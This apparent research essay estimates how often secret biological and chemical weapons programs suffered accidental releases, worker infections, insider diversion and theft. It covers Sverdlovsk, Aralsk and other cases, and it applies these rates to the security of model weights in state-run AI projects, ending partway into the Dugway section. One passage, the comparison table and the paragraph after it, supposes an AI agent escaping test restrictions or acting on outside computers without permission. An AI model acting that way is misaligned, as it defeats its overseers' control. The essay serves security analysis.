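# Base rates for escapes from secret weapons programs, and what they imply for the security of state-run AI projects

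## What is being estimated

Over the past century several states have run secret programs to make biological and chemical weapons. Some of these programs did harm that nobody in charge intended: workers caught the diseases they studied, agents escaped from the site, and people with access left with secrets or material. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) that the scenario he fears most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program". Jha has a stake in the matter because he founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Axios quotes, US intelligence agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the ability to make and use traditional biological agents, and they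 mention unintentional release among the dangers of newer techniques. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) describes accidental releases as already a serious vulnerability, and AI is expanding what biological researchers can do.

In a state-run AI project, a government would develop frontier AI (models that match or exceed the most capable of their day) under its direct control, wholly or partly out of public view. Its most dangerous products would be files and know-how, rather than the spores and shells of a weapons program. There is no long record of such projects from which to estimate a base rate. Secret weapons programs did leave a record, though it is patchy and partly hidden, and the question is how much of it applies to AI projects. Answering that requires first deciding what to count, over what period, and how sure one must be that an event happened.

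### The programs

The American biological weapons program ran from 1943 to 1969. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 whether biological warfare was feasible. The academy said it was, and President Roosevelt approved an organized effort the next year. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, reports that the main site, Camp Detrick in Maryland, employed about 3,800 military and 100 civilian staff by 1943. Scientists at 28 universities did further secret work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* puts spending on facilities and equipment at more than $40 million between 1942 and March 1945. The public heard nothing about the program until January 1946, four months after the war. The program then shrank to research, expanded again during the Korean War, and had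 a budget of $38 million in fiscal year 1966. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the army finished destroying its antipersonnel stocks in May 1972.

The Soviet program was older and far larger. A secret decree of 1928 placed it under the Red Army's chemical agency. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, divides it into two generations, the first working with natural strains of bacteria and viruses until about 1972 and the second using genetic engineering to alter them. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the later program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Some 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products as cover. Managers told new recruits not to talk to scientists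 in neighboring laboratories. Recruits who were promoted passed through four levels of clearance, and at the second they were told that the work was purely defensive.

Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that in 1992 the United States forced Boris Yeltsin to admit publicly that an offensive biological weapons program had existed and had continued until March of that year. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the program ever shut down completely, because three Ministry of Defense laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

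Britain's program began before the American one and was always much smaller than the Soviet one. Zilinskas dates it from 1937. The official timeline of Dstl, the British defense laboratory at Porton Down, puts the start of biological warfare research there in 1940 and anthrax trials on Gruinard Island, off the Scottish coast, in 1943. Anthrax spores can stay active for decades, and Dstl's *The truth about Porton Down* gives 1986 as the year decontamination of the island finished. Britain had already given up its program by the time it proposed a ban on biological weapons, around 1970. Japan had a program close to the Soviet one in size when the Second World War began, and France and Canada had smaller ones.

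The chemical programs were much bigger by weight. Porton Down opened in 1916, during the gas warfare of the First World War, and the Red Army set up its Military Chemical Agency in 1925. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that when governments eventually had to declare their stockpiles, Russia declared roughly 40,000 metric tons and the United States nearly 30,000. Eight states declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty. The total was 72,304 tons, nearly all of it held by Russia and the United States.

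### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg, American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, and at the end of 1971, when the text was nearly ready, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. From the treaty's start until 1992, the Soviet Union, a founding member, ran the world's largest biological weapons program in breach of it. A later attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

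The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took effect in 1997 and bans the same range of activities for chemical arms. It does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They verified the destruction of every declared ton, and workers in Kentucky took apart the last rocket, filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. The treaty had 193 member states at the end of that year. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the only United Nations members outside it.

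The difference between the treaties affects what anybody can count. Inspectors have weighed the declared chemical stockpiles to a fraction of a ton. For the Soviet biological program, outsiders depend on defectors, memoirs, interviews, Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006, and what the Russian government has chosen to admit. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the program up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied it.

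### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers. Developers begin with an architecture, a fixed plan for how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output. They then run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are called the model weights, and they contain everything the model has learned.

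Training a model to produce its weights costs vastly more than using them to generate a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The research organization RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. Somebody who steals the weights avoids the training cost. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled thief might infer it from them. Once the thief can run the model, the developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply.

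Model weights cannot be recalled once they have been copied. A stolen vial is missing from the shelf, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Recovering the thief's disk does not help much either, because the thief can have made any number of copies that work exactly as well as the original. Weights also do not decay. Gruinard Island took more than forty years to clean, but crews could treat a bounded area, whereas nobody knows where all the copies of a leaked file are. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked".

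However, frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorized transfer easier to spot than the theft of a document. A stolen model also does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable hardware, so the harm depends on who has it, while an escaped pathogen can do harm without an operator.

Algorithmic insights, the know-how for building a model, are also worth stealing, and they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. RAND's researchers concentrated on weights partly because these are easier to defend. Fewer people need direct access to the full weight file, and an engineer cannot memorize it but can easily remember a model's architecture. RAND's scale of protection for weights, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, mostly does not cover this know-how.

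### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, per unit of time at risk. The cases chosen as comparable form the reference class. Time at risk is the total time during which the event could have happened, measured in program-years, laboratory-years, person-years or, for AI companies, developer-years.

This example uses the American and Soviet biological weapons programs as the reference class. The American program ran for 26 years, from 1943 to 1969, and the Soviet one for 64, from 1928 to 1992, a total of 90 program-years. If, hypothetically, three events of some kind had happened in that time, the base rate would be 3/90, or one event per thirty program-years. A new program that resembled the old ones would then have a 29/30 chance of getting through any one year without such an event, and a (29/30)¹⁰ chance, about 0.71, of getting through ten.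 The chance of at least one event in a decade would be about 29 percent.

The dates in that sum are disputable. Franz and colleagues give both 1941 and 1943 as the start of the American program. Zilinskas begins the first Soviet generation in 1926, and the Soviet end date may be wrong altogether. These doubts matter little, because a few years more or less barely change a total of ninety.

The choice of unit matters much more. One event in the twenty years of the second Soviet generation is one in 20 program-years. If 45 facilities were operating throughout, it is also one in 900 facility-years. An AI project on a single site looks more like one Soviet institute than like the whole complex, and the rate per facility-year is 45 times lower than the rate per program-year.

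Widening the reference class can make escapes look rarer than they were. Open sources suggest that some twenty-three states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons program in the past century, and that most of those programs were small and short-lived. Including them all adds time at risk but few known escapes, so the estimated rate falls. Part of that fall would be real, since a small laboratory has fewer chances to go wrong, but part would only reflect how little is known about the small programs.

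### Five kinds of event

A single rate for "things that got out" would mix up events with different causes and very different consequences. Five kinds need separate counts.

A *worker infection or exposure* happens when someone inside the program accidentally comes into contact with the agent. The War Department reported 60 proven infections and 159 accidental exposures to agents of unknown concentration in the American wartime program. One exposed worker told nobody, fell ill, and recovered after treatment. In biology, an infection that a worker catches from the agents handled at work is called a laboratory-acquired infection.

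A *release* happens when a pathogen or chemical agent gets beyond the boundary of the program's site or test range, as anthrax spores did at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Sometimes an infected worker carries the pathogen out. Abram Berlin, deputy director of a Soviet military institute near Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague during a vaccine experiment in the 1930s, traveled to the capital to report on his progress, and infected two other people there. All three died, and the authorities moved the institute to an island far from the city. Berlin's case belongs on both lists, which is one reason not to add them together. Neither list includes deliberate acts, such as the US Army's planned test in 1950, which sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over the San Francisco Bay area, or Japan's wartime biological attacks in China.

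*Diversion* means that someone with authorized access deliberately takes material or data out. This includes an employee whom a foreign service has recruited, because that employee has authorized access. Ordinary trade is not diversion, so the term does not cover American suppliers' sales of anthrax and botulism cultures to Iraq between 1985 and 1989.

*Disclosure* means that someone inside reveals secret knowledge, or reveals that the program exists. The director of a major Soviet research facility defected to Britain in late October 1989, and by mid-March 1990 the British and American governments were jointly asking Moscow to shut the program down. Disclosures can also be unintentional. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defense minister, said in a 1938 speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first. The Kremlin considered this a gross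 indiscretion, since its public position was that only capitalist states had such weapons. The US Department of Defense carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviets apparently copied them. A defector who brings a vial or a disk, and not only memories, commits a diversion as well as a disclosure.

*Theft by an outsider* covers people who never had authorized access, especially foreign intelligence services. The KGB, for example, obtained exotic pathogen strains for the Soviet program and gathered intelligence on possible programs abroad.

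| Kind of event | In a weapons program | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Worker infected or exposed | The agent reaches a worker on site | A model gets past a test restriction but stays inside the project's own systems |
| Release | The agent crosses the site boundary | A model acts on outside computers without permission, or staff publish weights by mistake |
| Diversion | An insider takes out material or data | An insider copies out weights or code |
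| Disclosure | An insider reveals secrets or the program's existence | An insider reveals algorithmic insights or the project's existence |
| Theft by an outsider | A foreign service obtains strains or designs | Intruders copy weights or code |

The counterparts for diversion, disclosure and outside theft fit well because in each case a person copies, takes or discloses something, for much the same reasons whatever the secret is. The counterparts in the worker and release rows fit less well. A pathogen gets out through wind, water, a faulty filter or a sick employee, but a model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can get past a limit by its own actions, which has no precedent in weapons programs.

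### Grades of evidence

Secret programs attract rumor, and hostile governments have reason to spread it. Each event therefore needs a grade, and three are enough.

An event is *confirmed* if the responsible government or organization has admitted it, or if documents from the time, physical evidence or an outside investigation establish it. The wartime infections at American laboratories count as confirmed because the government admitted them. But an admission can be incomplete. The figure of 60 comes from a War Department press release that praised the program's "extraordinary precautions", so it is safer to treat that figure as a minimum.

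An event is *probable* if nobody in authority has admitted it but at least two independent sources, one of them with direct knowledge, agree on what happened. During the Second World War two German intelligence officers, Walter Hirsch and Heinrich Kliewe, collected what captured Soviet soldiers knew about their country's chemical and biological work. Much of it was sound, but some proved wrong. Matching stories from prisoners who had served in different places would be enough to grade an event as probable, but one prisoner's story would not.

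It is often hard to establish that sources are independent, because three books that agree may all rely on one witness. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a long history of the Soviet program together, and Smithson draws on it, although she also visited 16 of the facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, who lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top, according to Zilinskas.

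Every other case is *alleged*, meaning that the claim comes from a single source, or from several that share an origin or an interest, and cannot be checked. China and North Korea accused the United States of using smallpox, plague and cholera in the Korean War, and an international commission repeated the charge after hearing captured American pilots "confess". Leitenberg later concluded from Soviet archives that the Chinese government had orchestrated the affair as propaganda, so the claim is excluded. The United States has also made doubtful accusations. In the 1980s it concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Southeast Asia with a fungal toxin ("Yellow Rain"), but two United Nations field investigations were inconclusive.

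Each grade applies to one claim, and a single episode can contain several claims. The San Francisco spraying is graded confirmed, but the link between the tests and later illness is graded alleged. Over the next few years, doctors saw more infections with one of the bacteria, *Serratia marcescens*, in communities that the army had sprayed. Many civilian physicians blamed the tests, while the army called it coincidence. One family sued over a death, and the court held that the government was immune because the spraying was part of national defense planning.

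Even after careful grading removes events that never happened, the count still omits those that stayed secret. To account for them, an estimate needs a detection probability, the chance that an event of a given kind ever becomes publicly known. In the Soviet case, that chance may have been low even with honest witnesses, because few of the scientists knew the full scope of their own institute's work. A scientist might not have heard about an accident in the next building.

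## Releases from biological weapons programs

The best-documented release happened in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million people. Compound 19, a military institute in the south of the city, was making anthrax spores for weapons, seven years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, from infected animals or hides, and most recover with treatment. Infection from breathing in spores is much rarer and far more often fatal. Patients do not infect each other.

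### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Filters on the exhaust vents were the only barrier between the production machines and the outside air. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), relying on people who had worked in the Soviet program, traces the release to maintenance staff who failed to replace one of the filters. The most detailed account comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. As The National Interest retells it in *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note that it needed replacing. Bionity's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax leak*, which follows the same account, says the technician made no entry in the logbook, so the supervisor of the next shift saw nothing unusual there and switched on the machines, which ran for several hours.

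The first victims fell ill on 4 April 1979, according to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Doctors identified anthrax a week later, and from 12 April most suspected cases went to a single hospital. Workers buried the dead in one sector of a city cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible adults. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

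In 1980, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published articles saying that the outbreak was natural and that people had caught anthrax by eating or handling infected livestock from south of the city. Two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said that all 64 deaths were in the intestinal group.

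Meselson and colleagues reached a different count, 66 deaths and 11 survivors, and later accounts sometimes combine the two counts as 96 cases and 66 deaths. They began with a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man. They thought the list might include nearly everyone who died, but other totals are higher. Alibek put the toll at 105, and Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, put it at 85 or more. Investigators can link 66 deaths to individual people, so 66 is the safest minimum.

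Within six months, news of the accident had reached the West. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands, and early the next year it named Sverdlovsk and anthrax. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister, and concluded that the institute there had released spores into the air. Because people had gone on dying for nearly two months, they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle.

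Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to look at the evidence, was not convinced. The reports from Soviet doctors were mostly second-hand. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian and was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing extraordinary. In 1988 Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking Moscow to let independent scientists into the city, and in June 1992 he led a team there.

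Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had preserved tissue from 42 victims, and it showed that the victims had breathed in the anthrax spores. If they had eaten infected meat, the worst damage should have started in and around the gut. Meselson (1993) reports in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that all 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, and only nine had it in the lymph nodes of the gut. Most of the 42 also had damage in the gut itself, but the pathologists argued that the bacteria had reached it through the blood from the lungs.

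The team then interviewed families, checked gravestones, and mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

The team inferred the date of the release from five victims, army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it. The classes began on the morning of Monday, 2 April. City airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports for the rest of the month. People and animals began to fall ill two to three days later. A single release could also explain why deaths continued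 for so long, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. The slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. A standard model of how a cloud disperses in such weather gave a long, narrow shape similar to the one on the team's map.

The amount of anthrax that escaped is still in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which left open the possibility that the institute had been doing defensive research, as the treaty allows. American intelligence analysts argued that pounds had escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the American program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The dispute affects how the release is classified, because a leak from permitted vaccine work would be an ordinary laboratory accident. That explanation is unlikely, since people from the Soviet program describe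 a production plant.

Russian officers continued to dispute the entire finding. In a 1998 interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defense ministry pointed out that foreign scientists had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, which he thought one military release could not explain. He also claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that a release would have killed everyone within two or three days. However, five of the dead on the government's own list had lived in Compound 19, and long incubation times explain why the deaths were not all so quick.

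Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, extracted DNA from the preserved tissue of two Sverdlovsk victims. Only about 1.2 percent of it came from the bacterium, but that was enough to cover 99 percent of a reference genome. They found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance. They also found no mixture of strains in either victim, though they could not exclude one in others. The strain closely resembled natural ones from the region, and they concluded that the program had picked a suitable wild strain and altered it as little as possible. An outbreak strain that looks natural is therefore poor evidence that a weapons program was not involved.

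Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the region in 1979, privately told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak. On 27 May, thirteen years after the outbreak, a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted it. But by 1995, according to Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* ("Horrors of Our Town"), Russian diplomats were insisting that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever had biological weapons. The release is still graded confirmed because the physical evidence does not depend on Yeltsin's statements. The missing filter is graded probable because the account of it comes from people who worked in the program and no official document has established it.

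The toll depended heavily on the weather. According to a Los Angeles Times article reprinted in Dawn, the wind was brisk and blowing away from the city center. In a slower wind, or one blowing toward the center, the same mistake might have killed many more people.

### Aralsk, 1971

Eight years earlier, smallpox had broken out in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Smallpox spreads from person to person and killed about a third of those who caught it. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease in 1936 and had not had an imported outbreak since 1961. But the military's main open-air test site for biological weapons was on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the middle of the same sea.

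The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher on the *Lev Berg*, a ship that left Aralsk in mid-July to survey the sea. According to the official Soviet investigation, the ship stopped at Uyaly on 29 July, Komsomolsk-on-Ustyurt on 31 July and Muynak on 4 August, and returned to Aralsk on 11 August. A doctor there saw the researcher, noted a fever and a cough, and prescribed antibiotics and aspirin. On 27 August her nine-year-old brother fell ill, and a pediatrician diagnosed hives. The virus had been spreading for about six weeks before anyone suspected smallpox, on 21 September, when a doctor on duty examined another patient in the district hospital.

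Ten people caught smallpox. The three who died, a 23-year-old woman and two infants, were unvaccinated, while all seven survivors had been vaccinated at some point. After doctors recognized the disease, health workers vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks. They isolated several hundred people on the edge of town, stopped almost all traffic in and out, and disinfected 18 metric tons of household goods. The outbreak ended in October.

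The Soviet Union did not report the cases to the World Health Organization, though international agreement required it to, and American intelligence seems never to have noticed them. The outbreak became public thirty years later, in November 2001, when Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, described it to a Moscow newspaper. At about the same time, the Kazakh scientist Bakyt Atshabar gave the secret official report to a research center in California. Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation in June 2002, with an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories.

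Burgasov said that the military had tested a smallpox weapon on the island and that a research ship had come within 15 kilometers, although ships were supposed to stay 40 kilometers away. A technician collecting samples on deck became infected and took the disease home. Burgasov telephoned Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered him to say nothing more about it.

Zelicoff checked this story against the dates. The official investigators wrote that the researcher fell ill on 6 August, while still at sea. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to develop, which would put her infection in late July, before the first of the three port calls. When Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she remembered falling ill only after she got home, on 11 or 12 August. That fits her brother's illness about two weeks later. It puts her infection at about 29 or 30 July, when the ship was probably south of the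 island, and the wind there usually blew from the north. She also told him that the women on board were not allowed ashore at any port and that nobody else on the ship had fallen ill. If she was right, she could hardly have caught smallpox in a port.

The ship was also in port on 29 and 31 July, so the corrected date fits both a test and a port visit. Choosing between them depends on the researcher's memory, after thirty years, of not going ashore. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist in Rio de Janeiro, made the most thorough criticism in the commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas collected later that year. He noted that smallpox was then spreading out of Afghanistan and through Iran, and could have reached the Aral Sea ports by trade routes. Soviet officials routinely failed to report epidemics, so their silence about this one did not imply a military secret. The official investigators had also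 recorded that a friend of the researcher fell ill on board a day before she did, which contradicts her recollection.

Woodall trusted Burgasov least of all, because Burgasov had helped spread the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk. Some of what Burgasov said about Aralsk was wrong, including his claim that everyone infected had died. Woodall also doubted that the virus could have survived the journey, since the World Health Organization had estimated in 1970 that airborne viruses would stay dangerous for no more than about a kilometer. He concluded that the evidence was not enough to tell whether the virus came from a port or a weapons test.

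Other commentators were more convinced that a test caused the outbreak. Peter Jahrling, a senior scientist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, called the circumstantial evidence compelling. He suggested that only one person aboard fell ill because her work kept her on deck. Serguei Popov, who had spent more than 16 years in Biopreparat's laboratories, wrote that the Soviet Union had developed a smallpox weapon in the early 1970s and had tested it on the island. His testimony supports the claim that such tests took place, but he did not claim to have seen this one. Zelicoff replied that an imported virus should have caused cases elsewhere around the Aral Sea, but Soviet epidemiologists had looked and found none.

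Zelicoff also claimed that the strain was unusually dangerous and partly resistant to vaccine. Three of the ten patients had the rare hemorrhagic form of smallpox, against about 2 percent in a large series of patients in India. In Aralsk 3 of 25 household contacts of a vaccinated patient fell ill, compared with 1 of 48 in a study in Pakistan. The numbers are very small, and by Zelicoff's own calculation a difference between household contacts at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication campaign, answered that a single childhood vaccination gives little protection after 20 or 30 years, so he was not surprised that adults with old vaccinations fell ill. Peter Merkle, a colleague of Zelicoff's at Sandia, cited an outbreak among American military personnel in Japan in 1945–46 in which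 10 of 17 patients had the hemorrhagic form. But Henderson accepted that the first patient might have caught the virus from a test, and he regarded the outbreak as further evidence of Soviet work on smallpox.

The outbreak is confirmed, since the Soviet government's doctors documented it. The weapons test behind it is graded probable, though only narrowly. Burgasov would have known about a test because of his post, and the researcher's memory of the voyage independently supports his account, but he had lied before and she was recalling events from her youth. Genetic analysis could settle the matter if samples from the outbreak survive. Zelicoff and three other scientists wrote to a Russian laboratory in July 2002 to ask for samples, but had received none when he published his reply.

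### Smaller and less certain cases

In September 1952 British scientists were testing plague bacteria off the Isle of Lewis, in Scotland, when the trawler *Carella* sailed through the danger area on its way home to Fleetwood with 18 men on board. Nobody told the crew. The navy secretly watched the ship and listened for calls for medical help until the incubation period had passed, and no one fell ill. Officials had most of the papers destroyed, and the incident would probably have stayed unknown if some had not survived and become public about half a century later. The case is confirmed, and it counts as a release because the bacteria reached people outside the program.

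In 1942, Japanese troops in Zhejiang, China, advanced into an area their own side had contaminated. The usual figures are more than 10,000 casualties and at least 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera. They come from a Japanese prisoner, captured by Allied forces in 1944, who said he had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing. The claim is therefore unconfirmed, and the episode would not count as a release anyway, because the contamination was a deliberate attack.

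Several weapons program workers caught infections on the job that, unlike Abram Berlin's plague infection in the 1930s, did not start an outbreak. On 30 April 1988 Nikolay Ustinov, who headed a division at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, died of Marburg hemorrhagic fever after pricking himself with a needle. Tucker and Zilinskas learned this from a Soviet weapons scientist, and Alibek gives a similar account, so the death is graded probable. A colleague who caught the same strain two or three years later survived, and Russian doctors described the case in a medical journal in 1994. Three workers in the American program died of infections they caught at work, in 1951, 1958 and 1964, and Geoffrey Bacon, a scientist at Porton Down, died of plague in 1962.

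Atshabar also considers tests on Vozrozhdeniye Island almost certainly responsible for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope on the steppe in 1984 and again in 1989. The official explanation was pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease. Pasteurellosis killed about 200,000 saiga in Kazakhstan in 2015, more than twenty years after the test site had closed, so the earlier deaths could have happened without a military cause. The claim remains classified as alleged.

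### How reliable Alibek is on accidents

Several entries in any list of these releases depend on Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), the most widely read insider account of the Soviet program. Alibek knew a great deal about Biopreparat, but Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defense, which kept its work separate. He did not witness the Sverdlovsk accident, so his description of the technician and the note is hearsay, though possibly from people who were there.

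Ken Alibek's account of the Sverdlovsk leak is broadly right, but not in every detail. Others from the program also described a filter that nobody had replaced. But he dates the leak to Friday, 30 March, and the reservists who later died did not arrive in the affected area until the following Monday. The weather records and the victims' diaries are better evidence for the date than his memory.

Alibek is also the source for a 1953 accident in which a bacteriological facility in Kirov leaked anthrax into the city's sewers. He says that three years later a biologist named Vladimir Sizov caught rodents nearby that carried a more virulent strain, which the army adopted as a weapon. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (2008), Okinaka and colleagues found that the Sverdlovsk strain belongs to a group common in Europe and Asia. This is consistent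 with an origin in a Kirov rodent, but equally consistent with many other origins in the region, and the genetic evidence has no bearing on whether the 1953 leak happened. The leak is graded alleged.

Alibek's claim about an accident in China, like the one about Kirov, is only an allegation, and it is much weaker. According to *Biohazard*, Soviet intelligence suspected that there was a biological weapons plant near the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nor. Two epidemics of hemorrhagic fever broke out in that area in the late 1980s, and Soviet analysts attributed them to an accident at the plant. Alibek was passing on the conclusions of a rival state's intelligence service, which had no access to the site. China denies having had a biological weapons program.

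Zelicoff pointed out that Alibek did not publicly describe smallpox tests on Vozrozhdeniye Island until after Burgasov's interview, nine years after leaving Russia, and inferred that Alibek's knowledge of the smallpox work was incomplete. Henderson disagreed and said that Alibek had been quite specific about that work. If Zelicoff is right, the most senior Biopreparat official to leave the Soviet program may have known nothing of its second-worst known release. So an accident could have happened even if Alibek did not mention it, especially at a military site.

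### Why the 1977 influenza does not belong on the list

Lists of laboratory accidents often include the H1N1 influenza that appeared in northeastern China in May 1977 and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. H1N1 viruses had vanished from people in 1957. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one was almost the same as strains from 1949 and 1950, so it had almost certainly been frozen since then. The illness was mostly mild and mainly affected people under about 25, who had never been exposed to the virus.

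None of this is evidence of a weapons program. Vaccine researchers had ordinary reasons to keep old strains, and an outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in vaccines. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers select for when they make live vaccines. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese reported that a Chinese colleague had told him the virus came from a trial in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. If so, the army's role was to supply volunteers for a vaccine trial, and nothing escaped from a weapons laboratory. The virus's country of origin is also unclear.

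Including the case would also distort any estimate of harm, because a single worldwide epidemic would outweigh every other entry. It belongs with accidents in civilian research, as a serious warning about frozen strains.

### The cases compared

The last column gives the delay between the event and the first public account that named it, unless otherwise noted. The table omits the 1977 influenza, the antelope deaths, and the worker deaths in the American and British programs.

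| Date | Program | Agent | Cause and grade | Harm | How it became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Soviet | Plague | Infected researcher traveled to Moscow; probable | 3 deaths | Soviet scientist's manuscript, 1998 | Up to about 60 years |
| 1942 | Japanese | Cholera and others | Troops entered an area their own side had contaminated; alleged, and a deliberate attack | 1,700 or more deaths claimed | Prisoner's statement to the Allies, 1944 | 2 years to the Allies, longer to the public |
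| 1952 | British | Plague | Trawler crossed a test area; confirmed | None | Surviving official files | About 50 years |
| 1953 | Soviet | Anthrax | Leak into the sewers of Kirov; alleged | None reported | Alibek's account, 1999 | About 46 years |
| 1971 | Soviet | Smallpox | Open-air test near a ship; outbreak confirmed, test probable | 10 cases, 3 deaths | Burgasov's interview, 2001; official report, 2002 | 30 years |
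| 1979 | Soviet | Anthrax | Exhaust filter not replaced; release confirmed, filter probable | At least 66 deaths | Émigré newspaper, 1979; Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | 6 months to first reports, 13 years to admission |
| 1988 | Soviet | Marburg virus | Needle accident, worker infection only; probable | 1 death | Former insiders | About 10 years |
| Late 1980s | Chinese, denied by China | Hemorrhagic fever | Suspected laboratory accident; alleged | Two outbreaks, toll unknown | Alibek's memoir, 1999 | About 10 years |

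## Releases from chemical weapons programs

Poison gas does not multiply, so the amount that escapes limits the harm a leak can do. Nerve agents, the deadliest kind, also cause symptoms within minutes or hours, while smallpox takes about two weeks. Chemical accidents should therefore be smaller than the worst biological ones and easier to trace. Even so, the US Army has never accepted responsibility for its best-known chemical release, which killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

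### Dugway, 1968

Dugway Proving Ground is an army test range of about 800,000 acres in the desert southwest of Salt Lake City. According to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026), army staff ran at least 1,100 chemical tests there in the years before 1968, and most Americans knew nothing about them.

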